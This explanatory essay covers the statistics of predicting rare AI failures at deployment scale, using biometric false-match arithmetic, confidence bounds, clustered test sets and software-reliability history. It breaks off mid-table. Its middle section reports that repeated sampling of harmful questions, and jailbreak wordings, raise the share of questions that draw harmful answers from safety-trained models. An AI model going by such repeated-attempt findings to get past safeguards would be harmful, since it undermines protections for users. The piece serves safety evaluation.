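# Predicting AI failures across billions of uses from small test sets, with evidence from biometrics

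## What is being extrapolated from a test set to a deployment?

Developers estimate how often an AI system fails by running it on a test set, a fixed collection of queries, and having a person or a program grade each answer. This gives a failure rate, which is the share of queries from a stated population on which the system produces a defined bad result, such as an invented legal citation, a payment to the wrong account or working instructions for making a poison. In deployment, meaning real use, the system receives many more queries, in a different mix. The people deciding whether to release it want to know how many bad results to expect in deployment, and they often have little evidence besides the test set.

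Test sets for language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Users of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, excluding business accounts, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). Weekly users have since grown from 700 million to the 1.2 billion reported in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If the average user still writes as often as in mid-2025, users now send about 4.4 billion messages a day, or 4.4 million for every query in a test set of a thousand.

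Biometric identification, which recognizes people by their faces, fingerprints or irises, faced the same problem decades earlier. Engineers test a matching program on a modest database, but the program must later search millions or billions of records. The field has standard terms for its errors and simple arithmetic for estimating them on larger databases, and much of both applies to AI.

### A rate, a count and a chance

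"The risk" of a deployment may mean any of three numbers. The first is the failure rate, p, which depends on the model and the population of queries, but not on the number of queries, N. The second is the expected number of failures, Np. The third is the probability of at least one failure. Each query succeeds with probability 1 − p, so if queries are independent, all N succeed with probability (1 − p)^N, and at least one fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

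Take a failure rate of one in a million and a billion queries. The expected number of failures is 1,000. The chance of getting through without any is about e^−1000, a decimal point followed by 434 zeros before the first other digit. The same failure rate looks very different at smaller volumes:

| Queries (N) | Expected failures (Np) | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
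| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

The top row is an ordinary test set. A model with this failure rate would come through 999 of every 1,000 such tests without a single failure, so a clean result is nearly worthless as evidence against the bottom row. (It does put a ceiling on p, the upper confidence bound, but with 1,000 queries that ceiling sits far above one in a million.)

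At the top of the table, the expected number of failures, Np, is almost equal to the chance of at least one failure. Np is a good approximation of that chance while it stays below about 0.1, but it is useless above 1, because a probability cannot exceed 1. In a footnote, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses Np to approximate the chance of at least one harmful output per day from a model that answers a million queries a day at a failure rate of one in a million. Np is 1 here, which is the correct average number of harmful outputs per day, but the exact chance of at least one is 63%. About 37% of days would pass without a harmful output, and about 26% would bring two or more.

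The quantity a developer needs to predict depends on the harm. Wrong answers about train times do damage in proportion to their number, so the developer needs the expected number of failures. For instructions that could kill many people, Jones and colleagues want the chance of at least one failure, because a single one may be catastrophic.

The two formulas also rest on different assumptions. The expected number of failures is Np even if failures are correlated, because each query still adds p to the total. The formula for the chance of at least one failure multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose the billion queries consist of a million different prompts, each pasted in word for word by a thousand people, and the model fails either on all thousand copies of a prompt or on none. With p still at one in a million, the expected number of failures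 is still 1,000. But there are now only a million separate chances for a failure, so the probability of at least one drops from near certainty to 63%, and any failures occur in groups of a thousand.

A more extreme case is a faulty software update that has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring and ruins all billion answers if it does. The expected number of failures is again 1,000, but the chance of seeing any failure is one in a million. So p and N determine the expected count, but without knowing how failures cluster, we can only say that the chance of at least one is between p and Np (or between p and 1, if Np exceeds 1).

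Queries also differ in risk. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can get a harmless answer nine times and a harmful one the tenth. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If p_i is this probability for query i, the expected count is the sum of the p_i, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − Π(1 − p_i), where Π means the product over all queries. When every p_i is equal, the second expression reduces to the earlier formula. When they differ, a few queries can account for most of the expected count. One query with an elicitation probability of a half adds as much to it as 500,000 queries at one in a million. A small test set will probably contain none of the dangerous queries, so Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on the riskiest queries in the test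 set rather than on its average.

### The vocabulary of biometric search

A biometric system compares two samples, such as two photographs of faces, and computes a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system declares a match when the score is above it. In one-to-one verification, a person claims an identity and the system makes one comparison to check it, as at a passport gate. In one-to-many search, there is no claimed identity, so the system compares the new sample with a gallery, the database of enrolled people, to find out whether the person is in it. For example, police might search their photograph archive using a picture of an unknown suspect.

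The basic error rate is the false match rate (FMR), the chance that one comparison of two different people produces a match. Searches have two other error rates. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return a match. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to find them.

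Raising the threshold lowers FMR and FPIR, because fewer pairs of strangers score high enough to match. But it also raises FNIR, because two photographs of the same woman taken ten years apart may no longer match. An FPIR therefore means little without the FNIR at the same threshold, since a system that never declares a match has an FPIR of zero.

FMR and FPIR are connected by the arithmetic of the previous section. A search of a gallery of N people amounts to N comparisons, and for someone who is not enrolled it returns a false positive unless all N scores stay below the threshold. That gives

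FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N,

the formula in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that runs the main public tests of face recognition software. The formula is the chance of at least one failure once more, with FMR for p and the size of the gallery for the number of queries. When FMR is much smaller than 1/N, it comes to about N × FMR. At an FMR of one in a million, a gallery of 10,000 people produces a false positive in about 1% of searches. A gallery of a million produces one in 63%, and with ten million nearly every search for a stranger returns somebody.

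Even in biometrics, this model has exceptions. NIST notes that most search algorithms make N separate comparisons, but a significant minority do not. Some adjust the highest scores between strangers so that FPIR stays constant as the gallery grows. The FPIR of such an algorithm can't be calculated from FMR and can only be measured by running searches and counting how many return a false positive.

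### More searches, or a larger gallery

An operator's workload depends on both the number of searches and the size of the gallery. The expected number of false positives is the false positive identification rate (FPIR) multiplied by the number of searches for people who aren't enrolled. NIST treats search volume and the make-up of the gallery as separate drivers, and of the two kinds of growth, only growth in the gallery changes FPIR.

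A system that searches a gallery of 10,000 at an FMR of one in a million has an FPIR of 1%. If it runs 1,000 searches a day for people who are not enrolled, it produces about ten false positives a day. If the number of searches rises tenfold, it produces about 100 false positives a day, although each search is as reliable as before. If the gallery grows tenfold instead, FPIR rises to 9.5%, and the original 1,000 searches produce about 95 false positives a day.

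For the staff who check the matches by hand, the two cases look nearly the same. For the person whose photograph goes into the search they do not: the chance of a false accusation stays at one in a hundred in one case and approaches one in ten in the other. The remedies differ as well. More searches call for more staff. To bring the larger gallery back to an FPIR of 1%, the operator has to cut FMR by a factor of ten, and without a better algorithm the way to do that is to raise the threshold and miss more of the people who are in the database. (An agency that checks a whole database for duplicates has both kinds of growth at once, since every new record is a search as well as an addition to the gallery, and the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the database.)

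Most chatbot use resembles running more searches against a gallery of fixed size. Suppose a hundred million people each ask one question. If another hundred million ask the same sorts of question, the number of bad answers doubles, but the chance that any particular answer is bad stays the same. A developer who has measured that chance, p, well on the right population can multiply it by the number of answers to estimate how many will be bad.

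Making repeated attempts at one goal is like searching a larger gallery, with each attempt corresponding to one comparison. Someone who wants instructions for making chlorine gas can ask again after a refusal, and needs only one attempt to work. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five small open models that had gone through safety training, without using any jailbreak (wording designed to get around that training). When they took a single answer to each question, built from the most likely word at every step, Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on this measure, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automatic judge graded the answers, and its mistakes over more than three million answers per model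 could account for some of the increase, but hardly for one this large across all five models.

AI agents are models that carry out many steps on their own with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A long agent task resembles repeated attempts because each step is another chance to fail. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of an error that spoils the task, a ten-step task fails about once in a thousand times and a thousand-step task about once in ten. This calculation is rough, since an agent may repair a mistake, or build on it and make things worse. Still, we can't predict how many long tasks will fail by multiplying their number by a failure rate measured on short tasks.

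The answer also depends on whether one counts failures per message, per user or across all users. Based on totals reported by Chatterji and colleagues, the average ChatGPT user sent about 26 messages a week in mid-2025, or some 1,340 a year. At one failure per million messages, a given user would have about a one-in-750 chance of meeting a failure within the year. Across 700 million users, that would be more than 900,000 failures. New users raise the total but not the individual's chance. When existing users write more, both rise even if the failure rate per message stays the same, much as a biometric search is more likely to return a false match when it covers a larger gallery. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started.

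### Where the comparison is loose

The operator of a biometric system can look up N, the number of people enrolled in the gallery. A language model has no gallery, and its developer may know how many messages a chatbot receives but generally not how many of them are attempts at the same thing, perhaps from several accounts. In an adversarial setting, the user chooses how many attempts to make and can stop at the first success.

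Repeated attempts at the same question are also less independent than comparisons with different strangers. If Llama-3.1-8B had a 1.6% chance of giving a harmful answer at every attempt on every question, 300 attempts would have been enough to get a harmful answer to 99% of the questions. In fact, a quarter of the questions had produced none after 10,000 attempts. The comparison is rough because the 1.6% is based on the single most likely answer to each question rather than a random sample, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. Some questions are much more likely than others to get a harmful answer, and asking the same question again doesn't change its probability. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewrites of a question could shift that probability by several orders of magnitude, so a person who varies the wording draws new probabilities as well as new answers.

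Finally, the mix of queries changes over time. Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which lets them isolate the effect of scale. They note that a distribution shift (a difference between the two mixes of queries) can also cause failures. Requests for help with writing fell from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests between July 2024 and October 2026, according to OpenAI data reported by Rijo (2026) in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. If a defect affected one writing request in 100,000 and no other requests, this shift would lower the overall failure rate from 3.4 to 2.1 per million without any change to the model.

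New uses, however, can make a test set less representative. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that requests to make, analyse or find images and other media reached 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026. It also reports that the share of messages from people over 35 rose in nearly every country over the year. A test set built before that release may contain too few media requests to give a usable failure rate for them. At 4.4 billion messages a day, 7.8% is about 340 million.

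## How many test cases does it take to measure a rare failure?

Suppose a developer runs a model on 1,000 queries and finds no failures. This result rules out failure rates above a limit that is easy to calculate, but it is weak evidence against a rate of one in a million.

### What a clean test rules out

A model with failure rate p gets through n independent queries without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. For 1,000 queries, this probability is 37% if p is 0.1%, 5% if p is 0.3% and 0.004% if p is 1%. By convention, statisticians discard every failure rate that would have produced a clean test less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the upper confidence bound, and it solves

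(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.3%, which still allows 3 million failures per billion queries. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure, roughly the number of messages that ChatGPT users send in a minute.

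The 3 in the formula comes from choosing 95% confidence. For 99%, ln 0.01 replaces ln 0.05 and the bound becomes 4.6/n. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% therefore takes only about 50% more tests, while making the bound ten times lower always takes ten times as many.

Three million failures per billion is the worst case consistent with the test at 95% confidence, not a forecast, and the real number may be zero. The 95% is how often the method gives a bound that holds. Claiming a 95% probability that p is below 0.3% would also require a prior belief about p. If a developer tests for 20 kinds of harm, with 1,000 queries each, and the true rate of every one is 0.3%, one of the 20 tests will find no failures on average.

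The calculation also assumes that the test queries are a random sample of the queries in deployment, that the grader makes no mistakes, and that each query is a separate trial. The last assumption is often badly wrong for test sets.

### A few failures

If the test turns up k failures, the upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k,

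where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i queries out of n. With k = 0 only the first term remains, and the equation is the one behind the rule of three. Each failure makes a given bound more expensive. To stay below one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million tests with no failures, 4.7 million with one, 6.3 million with two and 7.8 million with three. (These figures are for test sizes fixed in advance. A developer who keeps testing until the numbers look good will get a bound that is too low.)

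A two-sided 95% interval also has a lower limit, the failure rate at which the probability of seeing k or more failures is 2.5%. Its upper limit also uses 2.5%, instead of the 5% used for a one-sided limit. This is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which statisticians call exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation.

Language model evaluations that report error bars more often use an approximation, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate. It relies on the fact that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends these error bars, and they work well for a benchmark with thousands of questions on which a model scores 70%. The table compares the two methods for 1,000 queries and a few failures.

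| Failures in 1,000 | Exact 95% interval | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.37% | 0 to 0 |
| 1 | 0.003% to 0.56% | −0.10% to 0.30% |
| 3 | 0.06% to 0.87% | −0.04% to 0.64% |
| 10 | 0.48% to 1.83% | 0.38% to 1.62% |
| 30 | 2.0% to 4.3% | 1.9% to 4.1% |

The error bar is most misleading in the top row, where the model has no failures. Because p̂ is zero, the error bar has no width, and a test of 1,000 queries seems to prove that the model never fails. With one or three failures, the error bar includes impossible negative failure rates, and its upper end is too low. By 30 failures, the two methods nearly agree.

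In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small test sets to measure how often intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), the source of the bell curve, contain the true success rate. They drew true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated many test sets for each. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

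That figure is an average over success rates that mostly lie far from 0 and 1. For rare failures, the binomial distribution gives much lower coverage. If a model's true failure rate is 0.1% and the test has 1,000 queries, the approximate interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time, because 37% of tests have no failures and yield an interval of zero width. At a true rate of 0.01%, the interval contains it about 10% of the time. So the "few hundred datapoints" in the full title of the paper by Bowyer and colleagues is not a safe minimum for rare failures. The approximation's accuracy depends on the expected number of failures, and even a test of a million queries is too small if it produces only one or two.

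Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson score interval and a Bayesian interval to the exact interval, which they consider wider than necessary. The choice hardly matters after 1,000 tests with no failures, because all three methods put the upper limit at 0.37% or 0.38%. Where the methods differ, a developer making a safety claim has reason to accept the exact interval's extra width. The exact interval contains the true failure rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, while the other two reach 95% only on average across failure rates.

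### Thirty failures for an estimate

An upper limit on the failure rate is enough to decide whether a model is acceptable, but predicting the number of incidents requires an estimate of the rate itself. Biometric testers use the rule of 30, a rule of thumb from the speaker-recognition researcher George Doddington. Under this rule, testers need to observe at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured rate.

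The precision of a measured failure rate depends on how many failures the test produces. If a test produces k rare, independent failures on average, the count typically varies by about √k from one test to the next. For 30 failures, that is 5.5, or 18% of the average, and 90% of results fall within 1.645 times that amount, or 30% of the average. If 10,000 queries produce 30 failures, the measured rate is 0.3% and the true rate is probably between 0.21% and 0.39%. Narrowing the margin from 30% to 10% would take about 270 failures.

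Doddington's rule requires 30 failures, so the number of queries needed depends on how rare failures are. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, it takes about 30,000 queries to see 30 failures. At one in a million, it takes about 30 million, which is ten times as many as the rule of three requires to bound the failure rate at one in a million when a test finds no failures.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, which is often false in biometrics because testers collect several samples from each volunteer. If a fingerprint reader wrongly rejects 30 attempts, all from one bricklayer with worn fingertips, the tester has learned very little about the error rate in the population.

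### A thousand prompts from fifty templates

People who need 1,000 harmful prompts to test a language model seldom write each one from scratch. They may write 50 templates, such as a request for instructions to make some substance at home, and fill each one with 20 substances. A model that refuses the first version will probably refuse most of the others, so the other 19 add less information than 19 unrelated prompts would.

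Survey statisticians have a formula for this, since they face the same problem when they interview several people in one household. Let ρ, the intraclass correlation, measure how alike the results within a group are. It is 0 if two prompts from the same template are no more alike in outcome than any other two, and 1 if all the prompts from a template succeed or fail together. If each result has variance σ², the average of m results from one group has variance

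(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance. Dividing the number of prompts by it gives the effective number of independent prompts. The table does this for 1,000 prompts without failures, 20 from each of 50 templates, and then applies the calculation behind the rule of three.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective prompts | Upper bound on failure rate |
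|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.04 | 1.8 | 568 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 345 | 0.9% |
| 0.74 | 15 | 66 | 4.4% |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 5.8% |

The middle rows are approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. The bottom row holds for any ρ if the templates are a random sample, because one prompt from each template then gives 50 independent tests with no failures, which is enough to put the bound at 5.8%.

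*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured ρ on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated by changing the details in templates. For a small open model from the Qwen family, ρ was about 0.74. The standard deviation of the model's score from one draw of 100 problems to the next was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Error bars that ignored the templates were equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

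Other groupings matter less. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, Qiu's typical estimate of ρ between tasks from the same repository was about 0.04. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks, with and without adjusting for grouping. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the adjusted standard error was 3.05 times the unadjusted one. Since precision improves with the square root of the number of questions, those 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

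These are all tests of ability. A safety-trained model's failures may be more or less concentrated in particular templates than arithmetic mistakes are, and Qiu stresses that ρ is specific to each pair of model and benchmark.

Clean tests bring a further difficulty. Miller's adjustment adds a term to the squared standard error for every pair of questions in the same group:

SE² = SE²(simple) + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

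where s_i and s_j are the scores on the two questions and s̄ is the average score. If the model never fails, every score equals the average, every term is zero, and the adjusted error bar is as useless as the simple one. A clean test contains no information about how failures would cluster if there were any.

The estimate of ρ then has to come from other data. Qiu took it from separate problems or from earlier systems' results on the same benchmark, and widened the simple error bars by the square root of the design effect. That brought coverage on the GSM-Symbolic problems back to between 93% and 98%. A safety team could do the same with an older model that fails more often, if it assumes that the new model's failures cluster in a similar way. The correction worked less well when Qiu scored a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. With ten templates, the widened intervals contained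 the true value only 76% of the time. This matters for safety testing, where testers often want to count whether any of many attempts succeeds.

Writing more templates is more efficient than adding problems to existing ones. With ρ at 0.74, going from five to ten problems per template reduces the standard deviation of the score by about 2%, while doubling the number of templates reduces it by about 29%.

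Sampling many answers to each question raises the same problem in a purer form. Angell and colleagues sampled more than 3 million answers per model, but from only 313 harmful questions. If all of those answers had been harmless, they would have supported a bound of one in a million on the average risk of those 313 questions, but they would have shown much less about the harmful questions other people might ask. Even if 0.95% of such questions reliably drew a harmful answer, a random sample of 313 would have a 5% chance of including none of them.

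### Two hundred billion comparisons of 632,500 irises

Biometric testers can get a huge number of trials from far fewer samples by comparing every sample with every other, since N samples give N(N − 1)/2 pairs. John Daugman, who invented the algorithms behind most iris recognition, compared the 632,500 irises on a border-control watch list from the United Arab Emirates, which gave 200,027,808,750 pairs. In *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* (2005), he reported a false match rate (FMR) of less than 1 in 200 billion at reasonable thresholds.

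If those comparisons were independent, finding no false matches would put the upper bound on the false match rate at about 1 in 67 billion. But they aren't independent, because each iris takes part in 632,499 of them. Daugman noted in *Probing the Uniqueness and Randomness of IrisCodes* (2006) that the irises also came in pairs, from about 316,250 people who had both eyes enrolled. A traveller's two eyes are usually photographed by the same camera at the same moment, with both eyelids half closed.

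A version of the design effect shows how much the reuse could matter. Any one comparison has an iris in common with 2(N − 2) others, here 1,264,996. If ρ is now the correlation between two comparisons that share an iris, and the irises are otherwise independent, the design effect is

1 + 2(N − 2)ρ.

Reuse does no harm by itself. If every iris is equally likely to match a stranger's, ρ is zero and the 200 billion comparisons keep their full weight. The trouble starts if some irises match strangers more easily than others do, perhaps because eyelids hide most of the pattern. (Daugman adjusts his scores for the amount of visible iris, which should remove part of this difference.) With more than a million neighbours per comparison, even a tiny correlation has a large effect:

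| ρ | Effective comparisons | Upper bound on FMR after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 billion | 1 in 67 billion |
| 0.000001 | 88 billion | 1 in 29 billion |
| 0.001 | 158 million | 1 in 53 million |
| 0.5 | 316,250 | 1 in 106,000 |

The highest possible correlation in this setting is 0.5, which gives an effective number of 316,250. This is also the number of pairs one can form without using any iris twice. So the same data support a bound of 1 in 106,000 with no assumption about how irises differ in their tendency to produce false matches, and 1 in 67 billion if they do not differ in this way. The total number of false matches doesn't show which bound is nearer the truth. To find out, one would have to count the false or near matches of each iris separately and see whether a few irises account for most of them.

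Language-model testers can inflate their test counts in the same way. Combining 1,000 harmful questions with 1,000 jailbreak wordings gives a million prompts, but one unusually effective wording would affect a thousand of them.

### The limits of testing alone

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem decades ago. A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. They objected that nobody could show that a program met the requirement.

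Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system against a slightly different target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so the expected time to the first failure is more than 1.1 million years with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running at once.

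Testing still takes too long if programmers fix faults as they appear. Butler and Finelli took data from six programs whose failure rates had fallen as programmers removed bugs, and extended the trend to the target rate. Finding just the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. It takes this long because testing finds the frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except another long run without failures. A developer who retrains a model to remove a failure also needs another long run, because the earlier clean tests were of a different model.

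Butler and Finelli did find an exception, in systems that receive inputs slowly but can process them quickly. If a system handles one input a day in use, and a tester can run an input in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. They set this case aside because they were studying real-time software, which doesn't usually include such slow systems. But the exception fits chatbots rather well, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once without waiting for real users. The sampling by Angell and colleagues shows that three million queries are feasible.

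Two decades after their original argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that fast computers have made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubts are now whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that judges the results can be trusted. They also reject the fixed limits that other writers had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. How much a test can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. For language models, the scarce resources are independent queries that resemble real use and graders who judge the answers correctly.

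### What prior evidence can add

Developers usually know something about a model before they test it. They may have deployed its predecessor for a year, or trained it with a method that has worked before. Bayesian statistics lets them use this evidence by expressing it as a prior (a probability distribution over possible failure rates), which they then update with the test results.

In the simplest version, the prior counts as b failure-free queries that nobody has run. After n real queries without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p solves (1 − p)^(b + n) = 0.05, so it is about 3/(b + n). To reach a bound of one in a million after a test of 1,000 queries, b must be about 2,999,000, which means 99.97% of the evidence comes from the prior.

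Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion for running time. If an observer has no prior belief about a program's reliability and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, the chance that it survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of lasting 1,000 more, and an even chance of lasting another billion requires a billion hours without failure. An observer who wants an even chance of a million hours but will test for only a thousand must essentially believe from the start that the program will last a million.

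One possible justification for such a belief is a record of success with the same method. If a developer has applied the method to n earlier models, all of them met the target, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next model will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For ten earlier models this is about 92%, which leaves an 8.3% chance of a miss. Suppose the target is one failure in a million queries and a model that misses it fails once in 10,000. Such a model would still get through 1,000 test queries without a failure 90% of the time, so a clean result lowers the chance of a miss only to 7.6%. Averaged over both possibilities, the expected failure rate is then about 8.5 per million, more than eight times the target.

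Even this modest conclusion depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that the earlier models met the target, and that somebody established this from their use. The second is that the new model resembles them in whatever determines its failures, but Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. They were more sympathetic to improving a product in small steps, each with a long record of use, but only where the designers understand how the parts interact. Retraining a language model is hard to defend as a small step because it changes many of the model's behaviours at once.

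Developers can also try to build a very reliable system from less reliable parts. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one query in 1,000, and a separate filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000. Developers can easily measure both rates and multiply them to get one missed harmful answer per million queries, without testing 3 million queries. The multiplication is valid only if the model and the filter fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at failure rates this low, because that would require observing joint failures, which are too rare to measure.

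There is also good reason to expect dependence, because some inputs are hard for every system. Littlewood and Strigini note this about programs that separate teams had written for the same task. Suppose 1% of queries are hard, the model and the filter each fail independently on a tenth of those, and neither fails on anything else. Each still fails on one query in 1,000 overall, but both fail together on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often as multiplying their overall failure rates would predict.

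British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s dealt with this by barring engineers from assuming that any software, however good, failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety systems had to provide the rest of the protection. By the rule of three, about 30,000 independent tests without a failure are enough to support the one-in-10,000 figure.

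## What happens when every comparison carries the same risk?

The simplest way to scale up a measured failure rate is to assume that every comparison carries the same risk and that comparisons are independent. These assumptions are crude for most biometric traits but nearly true for the iris, so the iris is a good example for studying what they imply.

### From one comparison to a search

Under this assumption, the formula from the first section gives the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return a match:

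FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

For a small FMR, this expands to N × FMR − ½(N × FMR)² plus smaller terms. Using only N × FMR therefore overstates FPIR by about 0.5% of its value when N × FMR is 0.01, and by about 5% when it is 0.1.

N × FMR is still an upper limit even if the comparisons are not independent. *Defining Security Limits in Biometrics* (Durbet, Grollemund and colleagues, 2025) derives this limit from the Bonferroni inequality.

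### Checking everybody against everybody

An agency that wants to know whether anyone has enrolled twice must compare every record with every other, which takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons. Daugman, in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* (2024), treats this as a version of the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday likelier than not. A false match between two enrolled people, which he calls a collision, becomes likelier than not when

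(1 − FMR)^(N(N − 1)/2) < 0.5.

Take logarithms, replace ln(1 − FMR) by −FMR and N(N − 1) by N², and the condition becomes N² × FMR / 2 > 0.693, or

N > √(1.386/FMR) ≈ 1.18/√FMR.

At an FMR of one in 1,000, this gives 37.2 people, which matches the exact calculation. With 37 people there are 666 pairs and a 51% chance of no collision. Adding one more person raises the number of pairs to 703 and lowers the chance to 49.5%.

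| FMR | People needed for a likely collision | FPIR of one search at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 38 | 3.7% |
| 1 in a million | 1,177 | 0.12% |
| 1 in a billion | 37,000 | 0.004% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1.2 million | 0.0001% |
| 1 in a billion billion | 1.2 billion | 0.0000001% |

(Durbet and colleagues give a limit of about 100 users at an FMR of one in a million, but their own formula gives 1,177.)

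At an FMR of one in a trillion, a single search of 1.2 million people has about a one-in-a-million chance of a false positive, but the whole database probably contains a false pair. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of people, so a database ten times as large needs an FMR a hundred times lower to keep the same chance of a false pair. The bottom row is roughly the scale of India's identity database.

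The database size at which a collision becomes likely is a strict limit, though, because the expected number of false pairs at that point is only 0.69. A database ten times larger, with 12 million people at an FMR of one in a trillion, would contain about 69 false pairs, which a few clerks could review in a day. The agency may care more about the expected number of false pairs than about the chance of having none.

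### Why strangers' irises are all about equally different

Daugman's algorithm turns a photograph of an iris into 2,048 bits, called an IrisCode. It compares two codes by their Hamming distance, the share of bits that differ. A low distance means a match, so a lower threshold is stricter.

Corresponding bits in the IrisCodes of two different eyes differ about half the time, so the average distance between strangers is about 0.5. The spread around that average depends on how many of the bits are independent. For n independent tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads has a standard deviation of √(0.25/n). Neighbouring bits in an IrisCode are far from independent, partly because furrows run outward across the iris and partly because the filters that produce the bits give similar results for nearby points. Daugman (2016), in *Information Theory and the IrisCode*, found that 11.5 million comparisons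 of different eyes had the spread expected from 245 independent tosses.

The comparison has 245 bits of entropy, a measure of randomness. Scores between strangers therefore have a standard deviation of 0.032, and a threshold of 0.28 lies almost seven standard deviations below the average. If the trait had only 50 bits of entropy, the standard deviation would be 0.071, and about one pair of strangers in 770 would fall below 0.28. High entropy keeps nearly all the scores between strangers in a narrow band, so the threshold can be high enough to accept a poor photograph in which a quarter of the bits are wrong.

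The algorithm compares the two codes at several rotations, usually seven, because people tilt their heads. It keeps the lowest distance, which lowers the average distance between strangers' codes to about 0.45 and makes false matches up to seven times as common.

Faces have less randomness than irises, and some pairs of faces are far more alike than others. About 1% of people have an identical twin, and Daugman cites NIST tests in which face recognition algorithms completely failed to tell twins apart. Identical twins' IrisCodes, however, are as different as those of strangers.

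### More than a trillion comparisons

The coin-tossing model predicts an FMR for every threshold, including thresholds so strict that small databases produce no false matches. Many researchers doubted the predictions when Daugman first made them. Some early databases contained people enrolled under two names, so a correct match between two records of the same person looked like a false match. One such person among N keeps the measured FMR at or above about 2/N², however strict the threshold. In a test database of 10,000 people, that minimum is one in 50 million.

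Grother, Quinn and colleagues (2012) avoided this in *IREX III*, a NIST trial, by searching for people from one population in a gallery drawn from a distant one. They ran 311,427 searches against 3.9 million irises, or 1.2 trillion comparisons for each algorithm. The table compares the model's predictions with the rates Daugman reports from this trial and an earlier NIST trial with 1.16 billion comparisons.

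| Threshold | Predicted FMR | Measured FMR |
|---|---|---|
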